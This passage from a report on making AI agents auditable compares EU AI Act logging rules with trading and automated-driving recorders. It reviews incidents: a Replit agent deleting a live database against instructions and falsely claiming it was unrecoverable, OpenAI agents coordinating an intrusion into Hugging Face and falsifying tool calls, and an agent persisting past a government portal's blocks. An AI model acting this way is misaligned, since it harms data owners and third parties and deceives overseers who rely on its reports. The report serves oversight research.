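CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on May 30, 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 on June 14, 2027. If it keeps to those dates, companies with Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt. A company that follows a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act only after the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal.

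Two guidance documents from 2026 address auditing but create no legal duties. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety includes a principle of auditability. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February on identity and authorization for AI agents. NIST asks how agents could log their actions verifiably and how a company could connect those actions to a person's authorization. These are the right questions for an auditor, but the paper is an early step and sets no log format.

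### Trading rules: who decided and who executed

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when algorithms began to trade. Under the EU's MiFID II regime, which has applied since January 2018, investment firms must report their transactions to a regulator by the end of the next working day. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, these reports have one field for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for executing it.

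A person can decide on a trade and an algorithm execute it, or the reverse. Each algorithm needs an identifier that is unique to its code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it. If several people or algorithms take part, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The decision field applies only when the firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money, because otherwise the client makes the investment decision.

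As a form of reconciliation, the regime also requires firms to regularly compare their own trading records with samples of the data that the regulator received. Firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum.

In the refund case, reports of this kind would name the supervisor as the decision maker and the agent as the executor. Each payment would have its own report, so the regulator could see that $400 had gone out. But the reports would have no place to record the recommended $340, and both would name the supervisor, who approved only one payment.

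### Automated driving: who was asked to take control

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's input. The driver must be ready to take over when the car signals. After a crash, investigators need to know whether the car or the driver was in control, so the regulation requires a dedicated recorder.

The recorder stores each request for the driver to take over and its cause, such as a planned motorway exit, an unexpected event or a system failure. It separately stores when and how the system switched off, for example because the driver pressed a button, steered or braked. An investigator can therefore distinguish a driver who ignored a request from one who took over without being asked. If several events share a timestamp, the record must still show their order.

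If the driver doesn't respond, the regulation requires the car to begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The recorder stores the manoeuvre as well. Unlike Article 12 of the AI Act, the regulation expressly requires the stored data to be protected against manipulation.

The recorder can show that the car requested help because of an unexpected event. It is not designed to explain the car's decisions, so it cannot show whether the software misclassified a shadow as an obstacle.

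### What carries over to general-purpose agents

Both regimes show that regulators can require a whole industry to record different stages of a decision in separate fields. Several of their rules would suit agents with little change. A company could give each version of an agent a permanent identifier, record the executor separately from the decision maker, and log each request for help and its response as separate entries. If the company also recorded the cause of each handover from a short list, an auditor could count how many resulted from missing information and how many from a failed tool.

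Other parts depend on how narrow these activities are. A trade has an instrument, a price and a quantity, and a car on a motorway has few possible maneuvers. An agent may refund an order, rewrite a file and email a supplier within one task, so no short list of fields can describe every action. Regulators could standardize the common fields, such as who proposed, authorized and executed an action, and let the other fields vary by tool.

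Responsibility is also harder to assign for agents. The trading rules name one primary decision maker, but an auditor of agents may need the whole chain of delegation. The car's recorder has to distinguish only two possible drivers, whereas people and several agents can work on the same task at once, and a supervisor may take 17 minutes to answer instead of ten seconds.

Trading reports also go to an outside regulator, and another party to the trade often files its own. When an agent fills in a form on an unfamiliar website, there may be no other party required to keep a matching record. Neither regime covers stored text that an agent has summarized and merged over several months, so regulators would have to write rules for tracing memory from scratch.

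The table compares the rules for each mechanism. The AI Act column covers high-risk systems only, and the standards column covers drafts that may still change.

| Mechanism | EU AI Act | Draft standards | Older regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic event log | Requires | Require | Both require |
| Recommendation separate from action | Omits | List outputs and decisions separately, as an option | Trading separates decision from execution, but omits the recommendation |
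| Record of human approval | Requires verifiers' identities for remote biometric identification; otherwise implies at most | Human intervention triggers logging | Trading names the decision maker; driving records takeovers |
| Reconciliation with outside records | Omits | Require failures and retries, not outside confirmation | Trading requires |
| Memory lineage | Omits | Allow logging of stored data, without lineage | Both omit |
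| Uncertainty threshold | Omits; requires declared accuracy | Unusual inputs can trigger logging | Driving requires handover requests, without a confidence score |
| Safe fallback | Requires a way to stop safely, where appropriate; fail-safe plans optional | Require a record of fallbacks after errors | Driving requires |
| Tamper evidence | Omits | Require integrity needs to be identified, without a set method | Driving requires protection against manipulation |
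| Retention | At least six months | Longer where harm is irreversible | Trading requires five years |

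## What incidents and surveys show about current practice

The EU's logging duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, incident investigators mostly rely on whatever the companies involved chose to record. Incident reports show how useful those records were, and surveys of code, research and company disclosures give a rough idea of how common good records are.

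### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in November 2019. Investigators could use the car's data to separate what the software detected from what it planned and what its design prevented it from doing.

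| Time before impact | What the software detected | What it planned or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | An object, classified as a vehicle | No avoiding action |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The same object, classified at different moments as "other", a vehicle and a bicycle | No avoiding action |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path | Could no longer steer around it, and held back braking |
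| 0.2 s | The same | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

Uber had built in the one-second hold, which it called "action suppression", because it was worried about false alarms. The hold gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over.

A log of only executed actions would have shown that the car began to brake 0.2 seconds before impact. An auditor would probably have concluded that the sensors detected Herzberg too late, although the radar had detected her more than five seconds earlier. Because the data included the suppressed response, the NTSB could examine the design decision behind it.

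The driving data couldn't show whether the operator was watching the road. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display. Video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and a streaming company's records showed that a television program had been playing on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors. Investigators needed interviews and company documents to establish those contributing factors, and the full explanation took 20 months.

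### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway and recovered the data.

The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's posts, which include screenshots of his conversation with the agent, and statements from Replit's chief executive, who apologized. This is much weaker than the evidence in the Uber case. Outsiders can't inspect the full sequence of commands or check what the agent had read before it ran them.

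The agent made three claims, some easier to check than others. It admitted deleting the data, and the missing records confirmed this. It said recovery was impossible, but the rollback worked. It also said it had "panicked", which nobody can confirm from an explanation written afterwards. Someone who believed the false claim about recovery might have rebuilt the database by hand. Auditors usually worry about agents that falsely report success, but this agent falsely reported a permanent loss.

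Lemkin discovered the deletion quickly because he was using the application himself. He complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce his instruction, which existed only as text for the agent to follow. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

### What the Hugging Face logs established

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine the agents' logs on its premises for six days. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the limits of its evidence.

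The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of an improvised message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They could also reconstruct how some agents assigned work to others.

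The order of events was harder to establish. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the times, and OpenAI retrieved exact ones for 20 tool calls so they could check their method.

The selection of transcripts was also a problem. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack happened, but it doesn't reliably show what the other agents on the board were doing. After the investigators questioned whether the set was complete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, including some from the first set.

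The investigators then tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one, a form of reconciliation that let them estimate how much they were missing. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the set captured only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps.

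The investigators were less certain that the records were intact. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified calls that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent successfully edit or delete old messages or transcripts, but they couldn't rule it out. Agents had administrator access to the system that held the board by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. If OpenAI had regularly given a hash of the board to an outside party, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the earlier messages.

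The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading, though it found no specific case of this.

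Even complete transcripts would not have explained why the models behaved this way. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether they can trace misbehavior to particular training runs that rewarded it. That requires training records, which an agent's action log doesn't contain. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

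### Three alerts before anyone made the connection

The logs existed throughout, but OpenAI took weeks to understand them. Its technical report gives a detailed timeline, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several of the events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The first alert in the timeline came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using an internal software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

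After a second alert on July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the repository. OpenAI took it offline that day and made changes, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

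A third alert, on July 19, led OpenAI to files that the agents had stored outside the company, including login credentials for Hugging Face. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. Neither company had been able to identify the agents as the attackers from its own records, but with both sets of records they connected the cases within a day.

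OpenAI recognized its role about nine days after the break-in began and more than three weeks after the first alert. The June responders had already identified the message board, but that information didn't reach the people who could have judged what it meant. More detailed logs wouldn't have fixed that. The importance of an alert is easier to see in hindsight, though, and a large research network produces many that turn out to be harmless.

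### The Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. This access took much longer to discover. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

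| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency finds the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
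| September 19 | The minister's team informs the prime minister's office | 92 |

Some reports date the access to June 18, the date in California at the time. Counting from then to the email's Australian date gives 84 days instead of 83.

OpenAI found the access only because it had kept records of its agents' runs and later searched them. It began the search after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that incident, the Medicare access might have remained unknown for much longer. The portal's systems hadn't alerted anyone, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a government investigation would examine why.

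Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent hadn't accepted "no" for an answer. If either OpenAI or the agency had set up an alert for repeated refusals, it might have drawn attention to the run the same day.

OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the agency after documenting the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. A company that expects to audit its agents' access to other organizations therefore also needs a way to reach the right person there.

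Services Australia's security team searched the agency's own logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI had reported, and was still searching on September 18. The government also looked into three other public websites that OpenAI's agents might have used. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those interactions appeared normal and involved only public information.

The two organizations' descriptions of the incident are hard to compare. According to a briefing for the minister, there was no evidence that anyone had accessed "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". OpenAI told Information Age that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The statements are compatible if "data" in the briefing meant personal data, but the minister couldn't have known that from the sentence. A finding of "no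 evidence" also depends on how complete the logs are, so investigators who report one should say which logs they searched and what those logs would have captured.

### A security scan of six projects

These cases involve a handful of companies. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence of how widespread the underlying weaknesses are. The scanner, Agent Audit, reads source code and configuration files without running them. It reported 617 security findings and classified 269 of them (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

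Nian and colleagues state that these figures measure security and don't directly measure auditability. They argue that the two are connected because a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions, and a system whose agents don't prove their identity to one another can't support findings about responsibility. The second part of this argument is stronger than the first, because a tool that accepts any input can still log exactly what it received and did, as long as it can't alter the log. A project could also pass every security check without recording any approvals.

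The scan's figures also need some caution. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the program's highest confidence category, so an unknown number of the others may be false alarms. That makes it hard to accept the total as a "lower bound". Larger projects also tend to produce more findings, and some of the six, such as Generative Agents, which simulates the inhabitants of a small town, are research software that few companies would use with real customers.

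A direct measurement would require researchers to run each project on a set of tasks and count how many of the necessary fields remain in its logs. *Auditable Agents* provides the definitions for such a test, but the scan didn't include one.

### Three gaps in the research

*From Agent Traces to Trust* examines published research instead of code. Wang and colleagues started from 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until they had 71. They report three gaps.

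First, few systems both record detailed provenance and use it for more than one purpose. One system might trace sources to verify an answer, while another might trace them to block an unsafe tool call. An auditor would want the same record to support verification, debugging, safety checks and recovery. The evidence is indirect because the comparison lists only each system's main use, so Wang and colleagues claim only that integration is limited, not that no system achieves it.

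Second, none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance. This finding has a firmer basis because they derived it by applying a fixed rule to their ratings of individual benchmarks. As a result, a company can't look up which of two agents leaves a record that an auditor could follow from a source through memory to an action, though it can compare how many tasks each completes.

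Third, few of the works report records that are tamper-evident or whose origin an outsider can verify. This may be because developers don't expect anyone to dispute their logs. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason, because hashing and signing add little of it.

The collection is curated, and Wang and colleagues warn that works missing from their tables may still exist. Seventeen of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed, and many of these are in the areas where the gaps appear largest, such as runtime controls and monitoring. The survey covers what researchers have published, which may differ from what companies have built for their own use.

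### What developers disclose

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, draws on public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by third parties. For many of the agents sold to businesses, they couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

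An earlier edition covered 67 systems and found external safety evaluations for fewer than 10% of them. The two editions selected agents differently, so the higher share in the later one doesn't show that developers have become more open.

Public disclosures may also differ from actual practice. A developer might keep excellent logs but describe them only in customer contracts, or advertise "full audit logs" that omit approvals. The index is most useful to someone deciding whether to buy an agent. If the public documents don't state what the agent records, the buyer has to ask before signing and should test the answer on a sample task.

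### Why well-recorded incidents are overrepresented

The Hugging Face incident alone shows that detailed transcripts and working alerts don't guarantee quick detection. Cases can also show which record settled a question, such as the record of suppressed braking in the Uber investigation. They can't show how often agents exceed their authority or what share of companies could explain it afterwards, because they aren't a random sample.

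Published incidents overrepresent organizations that keep good records. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur in a year, 100 at companies with detailed logs and 900 at companies without. If half of the first group but only 5% of the second are discovered and published, the public record will contain 50 incidents from the first group and 45 from the second. Companies with detailed logs will then account for more than half of the published incidents, but only 10% of all incidents. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the bias is realistic. The Medicare access, for example, came to light because OpenAI had kept its old runs and could search them.

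Detection times have a similar bias. Only discovered incidents have a detection time, so any average leaves out those that are still hidden, including the ones that will take longest to find. The nine days for Hugging Face and the 54 days for Medicare probably make detection look faster than it usually is.

When investigators depend on a company for access, that can also affect what gets published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report before publication. METR says it was aware that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A company with more to hide may never invite investigators. The NTSB didn't need an invitation in the Uber case because it had legal authority to investigate.

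Surveys avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on something having gone wrong, but their samples are also selective. Researchers study open-source code and published papers because those are available to them. None of the surveys described here examined the logs that companies keep of their agents' everyday decisions. To measure current practice directly, auditors would need to draw decisions at random from many companies, including decisions nobody has complained about, and try to reconstruct each one.
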